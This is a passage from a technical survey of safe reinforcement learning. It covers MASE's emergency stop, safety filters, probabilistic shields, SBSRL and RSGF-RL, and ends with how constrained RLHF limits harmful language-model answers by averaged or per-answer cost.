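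As in DOPE, the agent is pessimistic about cost and optimistic about reward, so it adds a multiple of the same quantity to its estimates of future reward. Because reward and cost share their features, when the agent learns about one, it also learns about the other. Unlike DOPE, GLM-MASE doesn't need a table of states, and it uses the emergency stop in place of a safe baseline policy.

Wachi and colleagues prove that GLM-MASE is safe at every step of every episode with high probability. After an initial period of $k_0$ episodes, its regret over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps also satisfies, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

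$$\sum_{k=k_0}^{K}\left(P^* - V_r^{\pi_k}(\rho)\right) \;\lesssim\; H\sqrt{d^3(K-k_0)}.$$

With 50 steps per episode and 10 features, the average loss per episode is about 16 over 10,000 episodes and about 1.6 over a million. The highest possible return per episode is 50.

The theorem gives no limit on the reward lost during the initial period, which lasts until every error bound is below $\zeta/2$. The bounds become that small only if the agent sees enough variety in its features. If the actions that pass the test never involve some combination of features, the initial period may never end.

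It also seems to last longer than the paper states, because the proof leaves out a square root. In the example with one feature, the proof uses an error bound of $C/(n+1)$ instead of $C/\sqrt{n+1}$. With $C=1$ and a margin of 0.1, the error bound must fall to 0.05. The paper's bound reaches 0.05 after about 20 observations, but the actual bound is still 0.22 at that point and takes about 400 observations to reach 0.05. The omission doesn't change the order of the later regret or affect the safety guarantee.

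### The version in the experiments

Good features are hard to find for a robot with many sensors, so the practical version estimates costs with a Gaussian process. This is a statistical model that predicts a function's value at a new point from its values at nearby points, and gives a standard deviation $\sigma_n$ for each prediction. The theorem for this version sets

$$\Gamma(s,a) = \beta_n\,\sigma_n(s,a), \qquad \sqrt{\beta_n} = B + 4\omega\sqrt{\nu_n + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)}.$$

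Here $B$ limits how rough the cost function can be, $\omega$ limits the measurement noise, and $\nu_n$ measures how much $n$ observations can reveal about the function. With this error bound, MASE is again safe with probability at least $1-\delta$. There is no regret bound for this version.

The experiments depart from the theorems in several ways.

| Premise of the theorems | What the experiments used |
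|---|---|
| An exact Gaussian process | A deep Gaussian process, which stacks several of them and approximates the data with 128 representative points |
| A cost function of limited roughness | A cost that is either 0 or 1 |
| A penalty that outweighs any possible return | A penalty of −1 |
| An algorithm that finds the best policy | TRPO with small neural networks |

The second difference matters most for safety. A binary cost jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of a hazard, but the kernel in the experiments, which determines how strongly the process correlates nearby values, describes only continuous functions. No finite $B$ therefore applies to such a cost. Murali and colleagues use a related premise, that the safety function changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. A binary cost breaks this too, because two points a millimetre apart on either side of the edge require an $L$ of at least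 1,000 per metre, and closer points require more. A smooth model fitted to such a jump can easily underestimate the cost just inside the hazard.

### Results in Safety Gym and grid worlds

Wachi and colleagues tested MASE on the Safety Gym tasks PointGoal1 and CarGoal1. The budget was 20 per episode, and MASE converts this into a threshold for each step by tracking how much remains. They compared MASE with TRPO, CPO, TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier, and Sauté RL, using five random seeds for each. The hazards were in fixed positions, as in the original tests of Sauté RL.

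MASE stayed within the budget in every episode, including during training. TRPO, CPO and the multiplier method exceeded it repeatedly, even after converging. Sauté RL was much safer than these three but still exceeded the budget in some episodes, and it needed more data than MASE to learn a good policy. However, MASE's final policy earned less reward than the other methods' policies. The paper's conference poster describes the reward as slightly worse, and Wachi and colleagues attribute this to the emergency stops, which they say prevent exploration.

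The stops were frequent, and many remained at the end of training.

| Task | Emergency stops during training | In the last 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 154 of 500 episodes | 24 |
| CarGoal1 | 397 of 500 episodes | 46 |

According to the theorem on reward, a fully trained agent no longer needs to stop. In CarGoal1, the agent still stopped in almost half of its last episodes, so its safety record depends on keeping the stop available after training. If stops failed as often as the humanoid's did, about 14 of the 397 stops would have failed. The stops may have continued partly because the penalty of −1 is far too small for the theorem to apply.

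A second experiment compared MASE with SNO-MDP on 100 random worlds, each a 20 by 20 grid. SNO-MDP is an earlier algorithm that first explores safely and then maximises reward, and it assumes a fixed threshold. When the threshold was fixed, both methods earned the same reward without any violations. When it varied over time, SNO-MDP had 87 episodes with a violation and MASE had none, and MASE earned 2.4 times as much reward. This confirms that MASE can handle changing thresholds, but SNO-MDP wasn't designed for them, so the result is weak evidence of which method explores better.

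### How much the emergency stop explains

None of the four main baselines in the Safety Gym experiments had an emergency stop. Having one both helps and hurts MASE in the comparison, because ending an episode early prevents further costs but also further reward.

The stop may explain almost all of the safety results. MASE caps each upper estimate at 1, so while at least 1 unit of the budget remains, every action passes and the Gaussian process has no effect. Even if the process were useless and always gave an upper estimate of 1, MASE would stop as soon as the remaining budget fell below 1. It would still never exceed the budget, because no step uses more than 1 unit.

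Any of the baselines could follow this rule, because it requires only a counter and a way to stop, with no model of the costs. The absence of violations in Safety Gym is therefore weak evidence that the error bound was valid, since only the steps that the agent took with less than 1 unit left tested the bound. This also explains how MASE could have no violations even though its theorem's premises failed.

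A comparison with ET-MDP in the appendix supports this. ET-MDP also ends episodes, but only after a violation. Its average reward and cost during training were similar to MASE's, although it exceeded the budget in most episodes. If it stops at the first step that exceeds the budget, it goes over by at most 1 unit. Much of the difference in violations between the two methods could therefore come from MASE stopping one step earlier.

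The Gaussian process can add the ability to continue safely when less than 1 unit remains, for example by steering the agent away from all hazards. Comparing MASE with the counter would show how much reward this ability adds. *SEVI* (2026), a method for robots that learn in the real world, was tested in this way. Several variants of it share one recovery controller and differ only in the rule that decides when the controller takes over, so any difference in results must come from the rule. One rule uses the predicted risk alone, and another also uses the uncertainty of the prediction.

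MASE's lower reward is harder to explain. Stopping in almost half of the last episodes must reduce the average return, and ET-MDP's similar reward suggests that this accounts for a large part of the difference. But only Sauté RL had the same constraint as MASE. TRPO ignores costs, and CPO and the multiplier method limit only the average cost, so these methods should earn more reward than an agent that must stay within the budget in every episode.

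Early stopping also makes average costs misleading in other comparisons. In a task where a one-legged robot's episodes end early, *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) found that one algorithm had a lower average cost per episode than another early in training, partly because its episodes were much shorter. The same algorithm was clearly less safe when judged by the longest run of consecutive costs relative to episode length.

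### Later methods without a universal stop

Wachi and colleagues left for future work a policy that would return the agent to its starting state in place of the stop. *Back to Base* (2025) partly addresses this with a safety filter that also guides the agent into a chosen region by the end of each episode. In its experiments, the agent consistently ended close to that region, while an agent with an ordinary safety filter was about as safe but ended far away. The trained policy still needs the filter when deployed.

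Murali and colleagues also require every step to be safe, and they let the agent enter a state only if it can get back to a known safe area through other safe states. Suppose a rover knows its current location has a safety score of at least 0.8, the minimum acceptable score is 0.5, and the score changes by at most 0.1 per metre. Every location within 3 metres is then safe, and the rover may visit those from which it can return. In tests on grid worlds and Martian terrain data, the method found nearly three times as many safe states as one based on Gaussian processes, with no violations. The method avoids the emergency stop by assuming that the agent knows exactly where each action leads, an assumption MASE doesn't need.

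SOOPER, an algorithm by Wendl and colleagues, uses a cautious policy as the fallback. This policy comes from a simulator or recorded data and is safe but earns little reward. Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic prediction of the cost of taking the action and then following the cautious policy. If the total is below the budget, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the cautious policy takes over while it can still finish within the budget. For example, ignoring discounting, an agent that has used 10 units of a budget of 25 can take an action if the predicted cost is 12, but not if it is 16.

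SOOPER also solves the problem of choosing a penalty. During planning, it treats a handover as the end of the episode and credits the agent with a pessimistic estimate of what the cautious policy would still earn. The agent then has a reason to avoid handovers exactly when it can do better itself. Wendl and colleagues prove that every training policy is safe with high probability, and they bound the regret from the first episode onwards. "Safe" here means that the expected total cost stays within the budget, which is a weaker requirement than MASE's. They leave constraints on particular states to future work. Their proof, too, assumes smooth costs and a reliable error bound, while the practical version estimates uncertainty from the disagreement between several neural networks.

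SOOPER stayed within its limits in five simulated tasks where the real dynamics differed from those used to train the cautious policy. It also learned on a real remote-controlled race car that had to drive around three tyres. Over five runs, it roughly doubled the cautious policy's reward and met the safety constraint throughout.

MASE's lead author has since moved most of the learning offline. Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, argue that it is inherently difficult to combine high reward with guaranteed safety when an agent learns online. They first train a policy on recorded episodes, with a target reward and a target cost as additional inputs. The policy doesn't hit these targets exactly, so the agent adjusts them cautiously in the real environment, using Gaussian processes to predict the results. A smooth model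 is more plausible here than in MASE. The cost of a single step may jump from 0 to 1, but the average cost of an episode should change gradually with the targets. The guarantee covers only this average, and it requires nearly deterministic transitions.

The main experimental evidence for MASE is still the original paper's, because independent tests are hard to find. Wendl and colleagues criticise MASE's emergency stop but don't include the method in their experiments, which compare SOOPER with three others, including CRPO. *SafeExplorer* (2026), which trains walking robots with a recovery policy, also leaves out MASE and uses CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and two earlier recovery methods as baselines.

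## Other algorithms that carry guarantees into practice

MASE depends on an emergency stop that works from every state. Other researchers have tried to guarantee safety with a fallback policy, a learned model with known error bounds, or a limit on how each update may change the policy.

### Training inside a safety filter

A safety filter checks every action the agent proposes and replaces it if it could lead to a violation. The guarantee doesn't depend on how the agent learns, so it holds even for a neural network that has barely begun to train. A common objection, raised in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, is that filters can make a system safe but don't directly address the problem of finding the best policy under a constraint.

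A filter can also make a policy fail if the policy was trained without it. Suppose a delivery robot learns in a simulator to take the shortest route, which crosses a narrow ledge. On the real robot, the filter forces a turn back at the ledge, but the policy keeps steering the robot there, so it never delivers the parcel.

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that a filter need not cost any reward in the long run if the agent trains with it in place. Their constraint is that the agent must never enter a failure state, with probability one and without a time limit. Let $S^*$ be the set of feasible states. An action is safe in a feasible state if every next state it can lead to is also feasible. A perfect filter $\phi$ then has two properties:

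- Whatever action the agent proposes in a feasible state, the filter outputs a safe one.
- If the proposed action is already safe, the filter leaves it unchanged.

During training, the agent treats the filter as part of the environment. It proposes an action $a$, the robot carries out $\phi(s,a)$, and the agent observes the reward and the next state. Any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can learn from this without any information about the filter.

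The proof compares the best value an agent can achieve behind the filter with the best value among policies that take only safe actions. Suppose that a robot has five actions in some state and two of them are safe. Behind the filter, all five are still available, but each now does one of two things. The agent can still choose either safe action, because the filter lets both through, and it can't do anything else. The best of the five filtered actions is therefore as good as the best of the two safe ones:

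$$\max_{a \in A}\Big\{ r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s') \mid s,\phi(s,a)\big]\Big\} \;=\; \max_{a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s') \mid s,a\big]\Big\}.$$

Setting either side equal to $V(s)$ gives the equation for the optimal value. With discounting, this equation has only one solution, so the two optimal values are the same. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best one behind the filter is therefore also within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy, as long as the filter stays on after training. In the delivery example, the agent learns that it makes no progress by heading for the ledge, and takes the longer road.

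The theorem resolves the objection when the constraint is that failure must never happen. It also covers a budget that must hold almost surely, if the state includes the remaining budget and failure means exceeding it. It doesn't cover a limit on expected cost, because whether an action is acceptable under that limit depends on what the policy does in other episodes.

### Why a perfect filter is hard to build

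The first property is enough to make training safe, but the optimality result needs both. Many filters lack the second property. A filter based on a barrier function, for example, may slow a car long before it has to brake, which changes actions that were already safe. If a filter confines the agent to part of $S^*$, the same argument shows only that the agent can learn the best policy for that part.

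The designer has to know $S^*$ exactly to build a perfect filter. Oh and colleagues say that the standard numerical method doesn't scale beyond six continuous state variables, but the observations in their experiments contain 40 or 72 numbers.

$S^*$ may also be empty. If normally distributed noise affects every state variable, any next state is possible after any action, so no action is safe in the required sense and no perfect filter exists. The theorem therefore suits systems with bounded disturbances.

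The theorem shows that an algorithm that converges in ordinary problems also converges behind the filter, provided the agent still explores enough, but it does not show how fast. Most deep algorithms have no convergence proof to carry over, so in practice the useful part is the guarantee of safety during training.

### Filters for a simulated car

Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on a car from Safety Gymnasium. In one task the car had to reach a goal without hitting four pillars or a surrounding wall. In the other it had to drive quickly around a circle inside a walled square. They trained a fallback policy to avoid collisions and a network to estimate the reachability value, which is the worst value the constraint will ever take. One filter accepts an action if this network classifies it as safe. The other simulates the action, followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback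 policy, and accepts the action only if the simulated car slows almost to a stop.

They trained soft actor-critic with these filters and compared it with CPO and with an unfiltered soft actor-critic whose episodes ended at the first violation. Over five random seeds per task, the agent with the simulation-based filter had no violations, and the agent with the network-based filter had some, but fewer than either comparison method. Both filtered agents' final returns were at least as high as those of the comparison methods. On the circle, the simulation-based filter also led to faster learning and a higher final return, probably because an unfiltered agent that tries to drive fast keeps hitting the wall and wasting episodes.

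The violation counts leave out the training of the fallback policy, which took 2 million steps, compared with 100,000 for the goal task. Nothing protected the car while it learned to avoid collisions. This is harmless in a simulator, but to use the method on a real car, the designer would need a simulator accurate enough to train the fallback policy and then check every action. In these experiments, the filter made its predictions with the same simulator that ran the task. The filter also assumes that the car is safe once it is stationary, an assumption that doesn't carry over to a running humanoid.

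The reward results are encouraging, but they don't confirm the optimality theorem. The simulation-based filter rejects a safe action whenever this particular fallback policy can't stop the car in time, so it lacks the second property. Nobody knows the best safe return in these tasks, so matching CPO doesn't show that the agents were optimal either.

### A shield that allows some risk

A designer who can't rule out failure may still want to limit its probability. For this purpose, Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build a shield that limits the probability of ever reaching a state labeled unsafe to at most $p$. This is a joint chance constraint without a time limit. A filter that uses only the current state can't enforce it exactly, because how much risk an action can be allowed depends on the risk the agent takes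 elsewhere.

Their solution is to add a risk level $q$ to the state, which starts at $p$ and works much like a remaining budget. Let $\beta(s)$ be the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state that any policy can achieve from $s$. At each step, the agent chooses an action and also a new risk level $q'(s')$ for every state it might reach next. The choice has to satisfy

$$\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\,q'(s') \le q, \qquad q'(s') \ge \beta(s').$$

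Suppose the current level is 0.05. An action leads to an open floor with probability 0.9, where the agent can avoid all further risk, and to a corridor with probability 0.1, where the lowest achievable risk is 0.2. The action needs a level of at least $0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.02$, so the shield permits it. The agent can divide the remaining 0.03 between the two outcomes. It could give the corridor its minimum of 0.2 and the floor about 0.033, or give the corridor 0.5 and the floor 0, since both choices average to 0.05 when weighted by probability.

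Brahmanage and Kumar's rule for expected cost also gives each next state its own budget, but it fixes how the slack is divided, which excludes some feasible policies. Here the agent learns the division, so the best policy remains available. The agent may also choose randomly between two actions, and the first condition then applies to their average.

The first condition never lets the risk level rise on average, so the level averages at most $p$ at every step. It is also 1 in every unsafe state, because $\beta$ is 1 there. If more than a share $p$ of episodes reached an unsafe state, the average level at the end would exceed $p$, so at most a share $p$ can reach one. This guarantee holds for every policy that acts through the shield, including a neural network with random weights at the start of training. With a limit of 5 percent, about 50 of every 1,000 training episodes may still contain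 a violation.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that the best policy inside the shield solves the original constrained problem when $\beta$ is exact. Ordinary value iteration approaches $\beta$ from below, which would make the shield too permissive. They therefore use interval iteration, which also gives an upper bound. As this bound approaches $\beta$, the reward of the best shielded policy approaches the optimum, provided some policy has a risk strictly below $p$.

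The main restriction is that the designer must know the transition probabilities that matter for safety, and the number of states must be finite. The model can be smaller when much of the task is irrelevant to safety. In a version of Pacman, for example, the shield needs a model of how the ghost moves but not of where the coins are. This still leaves more than 100,000 states, which the method could handle.

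They tested PPO behind the shield in six environments. One is similar to the media-streaming problem on which Bura and colleagues tested DOPE. DOPE only had to limit its average use of the fast connection, whereas the shielded agent must use it for at most 20 of 40 steps in 99.9 percent of episodes. The shielded agent kept to its limit throughout training in all six environments and earned close to the maximum reward in the four grid worlds. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian also seemed to learn the constraints, but neither optimised the reward in every environment.

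Shielded PPO learned somewhat more slowly than unconstrained PPO. The delay was largest in two grid worlds where the direct route carries a high risk of falling into lava and the agent has to find a detour.

### Shielding with a backup policy

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) describes a shield designed to work even when the transition probabilities are unknown. The agent trains a task policy to pursue reward and a backup policy to make violations as unlikely as possible. At step $t$, the shield estimates the risk of taking the proposed action and then following the backup policy. If this risk is below a threshold $\epsilon_t$, the task policy acts. Otherwise, the backup policy does. The thresholds must sum to at most the overall limit $\epsilon$, and the backup policy must itself meet that limit from every starting state.

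The violation can be a forbidden sequence of events rather than a single unsafe state. An automaton tracks the sequence, as it does for the temporal-logic rules mentioned earlier.

Fixed thresholds are simpler than a risk level that the agent manages, but they can forbid policies that meet the overall limit. Suppose the limit is 1 percent for an episode of 1,000 steps, and the designer divides it equally into 0.001 percent per step. If the only route to the goal has one risky step, with a risk of 0.5 percent, the fixed-threshold shield blocks it. The risk-level shield would allow it, because the total risk is half the limit.

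The strength of the guarantee depends on what the agent knows:

| What the agent knows | How the shield estimates risk | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Exact transition probabilities | Calculation | Safe from the beginning of training |
| Transition probabilities estimated from data | Calculation over a limited number of steps | Statistical |
| No model | A learned safety critic | The estimates converge |

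For problems with camera-like observations, Goodall and Belardinelli combine the shield with DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a neural model of its environment and trains on imagined episodes. The guarantee then holds only if the model is well calibrated. They report that the tabular versions behaved as the theory predicts and that the deep version reliably reduced violations compared with similar DreamerV3 methods. This reduction is a weaker result than the tabular theorems establish, as one would expect when a network estimates the risk.

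### Safe planning with sampled models

If a learned model comes with error bounds, an agent can be cautious without a filter by looking for a policy whose expected cost stays within the budget under every model consistent with the data. For continuous systems, nobody can solve this worst-case problem exactly. According to *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the practical version of ActSafe (As and colleagues, 2025) relies on heuristics, while the related algorithm SOOPER (Wendl and colleagues), which falls back on a cautious policy, adds a pessimistic penalty to the predicted cost.

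The paper's own algorithm, SBSRL, replaces all possible models with a random sample. It draws $M$ complete models of the dynamics before training and accepts a policy only if its expected cost is at most $\xi - \Delta_\zeta$ in every one of them. If $M$ is large enough, then with high probability at least one sampled model is within $\zeta$ of the true dynamics everywhere. The agent never finds out which one it is. It doesn't need to, because the policy meets the tightened budget in all of them. The margin covers the remaining error:

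$$\Delta_\zeta = \zeta\,\frac{\sqrt{d_x}\;T^2\,C_{\max}}{\sigma_w}.$$

Here $d_x$ is the number of state variables, $T$ the number of steps, $C_{\max}$ the highest cost of a step and $\sigma_w$ the standard deviation of the noise. More noise reduces the margin because it makes two similar models harder to tell apart. After each episode, the algorithm also clips every sampled model to the range consistent with the new data, so the requirement becomes less strict over time.

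The number of models needed is approximately

$$M \approx \ln(1/\delta)\,\exp\!\left(d_x\left(\tfrac{1}{2}B^2 + \phi(\zeta)\right)\right).$$

$B$ limits how far the true dynamics can depart from the designer's initial guess. The function $\phi$ (not the filter of the same name above) is defined so that $e^{-\phi(\zeta)}$ is the probability that a random model of one state variable stays within $\zeta$ of that guess everywhere.

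With four state variables, 100 steps, costs up to 1 and noise of 0.1, the margin is $200{,}000\,\zeta$. The theorem requires the margin to be smaller than the slack of a policy already known to be safe. For a slack of 5, $\zeta$ must be below 0.000025. With $B = 2$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the formula would require about 14,000 models even if $\phi$ were zero, and each unit increase in $\phi$ multiplies that number by 55. Since $\phi$ grows as $\zeta$ shrinks, the real requirement is far larger. The paper acknowledges that the number can be large but reports that far fewer models were enough in practice.

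SBSRL makes the agent explore by requiring its expected total uncertainty over an episode to exceed a threshold. If the most rewarding safe policy already satisfies this requirement, the requirement changes nothing. If no safe policy satisfies it, the agent has little left to learn and training ends. ActSafe instead explores for a fixed number of episodes before it pursues reward. SOOPER adds a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, and this bonus can need careful tuning.

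With probability at least $1 - 2\delta$, every policy used in training keeps its expected cost within the budget. Training also ends after a finite number of episodes, with a policy that is nearly optimal among those the agent can reach from its initial safe policies through a continuous path of safe policies. It may miss a better policy on the other side of an unsafe region. The proof can assume normally distributed noise, the case in which no perfect filter exists, because it limits only the expected cost.

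In simulations of swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart, SBSRL stayed within its limit at every iteration over five seeds and came close to the best reward. A version that applied the constraint only to the average model exceeded the limit in both tasks, so SBSRL's stricter constraint made a difference. On the pendulum, SBSRL reached a good policy sooner than ActSafe run with three or five episodes of pure exploration.

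The method then learned on a real remote-controlled race car, making 60 decisions per second to steer around tyres. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions. A small ensemble of neural networks replaced the theorem's random models, and the agent first learned from recorded drives of the same car. Over three seeds, it improved on the reward of its initial policy and stayed within its cost limit, while a version that used only the ensemble's average prediction had higher costs. This is good evidence that disagreement between models is a useful warning, but no theorem guarantees that at least one of the networks was close to the real car.

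### Limiting each update of the policy

RSGF-RL, the method in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, needs neither a fallback policy nor a model of the environment. (The letters stand for "robust safe gradient flow".) It works directly on the parameters $\theta$ of the policy network. Let $V_0(\theta)$ be the expected reward with its sign reversed, so that lower is better, and let the safety constraint be $V_1(\theta) \le 0$. At each update, the algorithm solves

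$$\min_{x}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\left\|x + \nabla V_0(\theta)\right\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \alpha V_1(\theta) + \nabla V_1(\theta)^{\top}x + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\|x\|^2 \le 0,$$

and then changes the parameters by $h\,x$, where $h$ is the step size. The designer chooses the positive constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

The algorithm takes the direction that satisfies the safety constraint and is nearest to the ordinary gradient step, $x = -\nabla V_0(\theta)$, which would be the solution without the constraint. If the policy is unsafe, so that $V_1$ is positive, the step has to reduce $V_1$. If $V_1$ is negative, the step may increase it by part of the remaining safety margin. The acceptable directions form a ball, so the solution has an explicit formula even when the network is large.

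The quadratic term allows for the curvature of $V_1$. Suppose that its gradient changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and that $h$ is below both $\beta/L$ and $1/\alpha$. Then

$$V_1(\theta + h x) \;\le\; V_1(\theta) + h\,\nabla V_1(\theta)^{\top}x + \tfrac{L h^2}{2}\|x\|^2 \;\le\; (1-\alpha h)\,V_1(\theta).$$

A safe policy therefore stays safe, and an unsafe policy's violation shrinks by a fixed fraction at each update. Unlike CPO's bound, this one permits no excess when the calculations are exact. But the agent has to estimate $V_1$ and both gradients from episodes, which weakens the guarantee.

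Suppose it uses $N$ episodes per update, $b$ is the largest bias of its estimate of $V_1$, and $b'$ the largest bias in any component of the estimated gradient of $V_1$. For a chosen sampling tolerance $e$ and $d$ parameters, define

$$\bar c = b + e + \frac{(\sqrt{d}\,b' + e)^2}{2\alpha(\beta - L h_{\max})},$$

where $h_{\max}$ is the largest step size. If the step size $h$ is constant, then with probability at least $1 - K\bar\delta$ the policy after each of $K$ updates satisfies

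$$V_1(\theta_k) \le \bar c + (1-\alpha h)^k\,\big(V_1(\theta_0) - \bar c\big),$$

where $k$ is the number of updates so far.

If the first policy is safe, the violation never exceeds $\bar c$, so a designer who wants no violation can tighten the constraint by $\bar c$. The policies also approach points, at best local optima, where no small change would raise the reward without breaking the constraint, up to an error that depends on bias and sampling.

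The required number of episodes per update is

$$N \ge \max\left\{\frac{2B_1^2\ln(4/\bar\delta)}{e^2},\; \frac{2d\,G^2\ln(4d/\bar\delta)}{e^2}\right\},$$

where $B_1$ and $G$ bound a single episode's estimates of $V_1$ and of each gradient component. With 100,000 parameters, $G = 1$, a tolerance of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.01, the second term is about 350 million. The failure probabilities of successive updates add up, so keeping the total at 1 percent over 1,000 updates takes about 490 million episodes for each.

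### From the bound to the humanoid

Mestres and colleagues used RSGF-RL to train a Unitree G1 humanoid to walk, squat and crawl in simulation, and a small Crazyflie drone to fly between targets past moving obstacles. They compared the share of episodes with any violation, which a joint chance constraint limits. But they trained with the cumulative surrogate described earlier, because the chance constraint itself tended to stall learning.

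While walking, the humanoid had to keep its body at least 0.67 metres high, nearly upright and balanced over its feet. When trained with RSGF-RL, it broke these limits much less often than with plain PPO and eventually earned a similar reward. In the squatting task, RSGF-RL was safer than both CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, and it earned more reward than CPO and almost the same as PPO-Lagrangian. Plain PPO did about as well as RSGF-RL once it had a suitable penalty for unsafe states, but the right penalty varied a lot between tasks. On the drone task, raising the penalties made PPO unstable, while RSGF-RL kept its violation rate low and earned a comparable return.

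The trained policies then ran on the real robots without further learning. In one test, the drone avoided two approaching obstacles. The tests on real robots were demonstrations, and the violation rates were measured in the simulator.

The theorem guarantees little about these results at the settings used. The whole squatting run used about 590 million steps, equivalent to 1.2 million full episodes, which is far fewer than the bound requires for a single update. For the humanoid, $\alpha$ was 0.00002 and $\beta$ was 1. With a tolerance of 0.1, the last term of $\bar c$ is then at least 250, although the discounted cost can't exceed about 100. An untrained humanoid is also likely to start out unsafe. Over the roughly 6,000 updates of the run, the theorem guarantees only a 6 percent reduction in the initial violation, even with perfect estimates.

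With $\alpha$ this small, the first term of the constraint almost vanishes, so any sizeable update has to reduce the estimated cost, even if the policy is already safe. This may explain the humanoid's safety record better than the theorem does. For the drone, $\alpha$ was 0.1, or 5,000 times as large. The paper says these parameters needed little tuning in the drone experiment, but the difference suggests that a designer can't simply reuse them for another robot.

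Mestres and colleagues list several of the gaps between their theory and their experiments. The experiments didn't meet the theory's requirements on the number of episodes or the step size, though the robots were safer than the guarantees imply. RSGF-RL uses an ordinary PPO update for the reward step and replaces it if it fails the safety condition, so the method filters updates instead of actions. PPO and the learned critics introduce biases that aren't tightly bounded. In the crawling task, the height limit fell from 0.3 to 0.2 metres during training, which the analysis doesn't directly cover.

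The methods also differ in what a designer must have before training starts, from an exact model to nothing more than enough episodes.

| Method | Formulation | Main assumptions | Guarantee | What the implementation drops | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety filter (Oh and colleagues) | Almost surely no failure at any step | A perfect filter and a feasible starting state | Safe throughout training, and no reward lost in the long run | The perfect filter, replaced by a learned fallback with a network or simulator check | No violations by a simulated car with the simulator check |
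| Risk-level shield (Hamel-De le Court and colleagues) | Joint chance constraint without a time limit | Finitely many states, with known transitions for safety | Every training policy within the limit, and close to optimal if fully trained | Nothing for safety, but PPO may miss the optimum | Limits kept in six small environments |
| Backup-policy shield (Goodall and Belardinelli) | Limit on the probability of breaking a rule about events | A backup policy that meets the limit from the start, and correct risk estimates | From safety throughout training to convergence only, depending on the model | Exact risks, which a neural model estimates in the deep version | Tabular tests in line with theory, fewer violations in the deep version |
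| SBSRL | Expected cumulative cost | Smooth dynamics with a known bound, Gaussian noise and a safe initial policy | Every training policy safe with high probability, and nearly optimal after finitely many episodes | The number of sampled models, and on the race car the Gaussian process too | Two simulated control tasks and a real race car |
| RSGF-RL | Limit on any expected episode score, including the joint chance constraint | Smooth objectives, limited bias and very many episodes | Violation limited by bias and sampling error, and an approximate local optimum | The number of episodes, the step-size condition and the chance constraint | Humanoid and drone, with violation rates from simulation |

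## Which safety constraint a language model is trained under

Developers often want a language model to be both helpful and harmless. In the constrained problem, the prompt $x$ is the starting state and the language model is the policy, which generates a response $y$. A reward model scores how helpful the response is, and a cost model scores how harmful it is. Training maximises the average reward under a limit on the cost.

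### Averaging over prompts

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) believe *Safe RLHF* was the first work to combine safe reinforcement learning with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way to fine-tune a model on people's preferences. Crowdworkers compared responses to the same prompt, separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and marked each response as safe or unsafe. A cost model learned from these judgements to give harmful responses a positive cost $C(x,y)$ and safe ones a negative cost.

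The original goal was $C(x,y) \le 0$ for every response. Dai and colleagues considered this difficult to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[C(x,y)\right] + d \le 0.$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of prompts and $d$ is an adjustable margin. A Lagrange multiplier sets the weight on cost during training.

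Because costs can be negative, very safe answers can offset harmful ones. If costs couldn't be negative, a limit of zero on their average would rule out all harm. Suppose the limit is $d = 0$ and there are ten equally likely prompts. The model's answers to nine of them have a cost of −3 each, and its answer to the tenth has a cost of 6. The average is $(9 \times (-3) + 6)/10 = -2.1$, so the model is feasible although it gives a harmful answer to one prompt in ten. If the nine safe answers had a cost of −10 each, the model would still be feasible with a cost as high as 90 on the tenth.

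The offset is hard to justify, because a lower cost mostly means that the cost model is more certain that the answer is harmless. One can read $1/(1+e^{-C})$ as the model's estimated probability that an answer is harmful. Lowering one answer's cost from −3 to −10 reduces this probability from 5 percent to almost zero. This seven-unit reduction allows another answer's cost to rise from −3 to 4, which raises its probability of harm from 5 to 98 percent.

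Safe RLHF still greatly reduced harmful responses when Dai and colleagues applied it to Alpaca-7B in three rounds. Crowdworkers judged 53.08 percent of the original model's responses harmful, compared with 2.45 percent for the final model, Beaver-v3. Human evaluators also rated Beaver-v3 more helpful. Seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100, gave worse results than the learned multiplier. But each round also used new preference data, and from the second round researchers added prompts that had provoked harmful answers, so the constraint alone doesn't explain the improvement over Alpaca-7B.

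### A limit on every answer

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this offsetting "safety compensation". They return to the stricter condition:

$$C(x,y) \le 0 \quad \text{for all prompts } x \sim \mathcal{D} \text{ and responses } y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x).$$

This is an almost-sure constraint on each answer, which is stricter than limiting the average cost separately for each prompt. To make it trainable, they penalise only the positive part of the cost. Leaving out a term that keeps the model close to its starting point, the objective is

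$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y) - \lambda\max\{C(x,y),\,0\}\right],$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score. In the ten-prompt example, the average positive part is 0.6, so the safe answers no longer hide the harmful one.

The RePO algorithm divides each batch of responses into safe and unsafe. It trains on reward alone for the safe responses and on reward minus weighted cost for the unsafe ones. The weight $\lambda$ rises with the average positive cost, up to a fixed maximum, and never falls.

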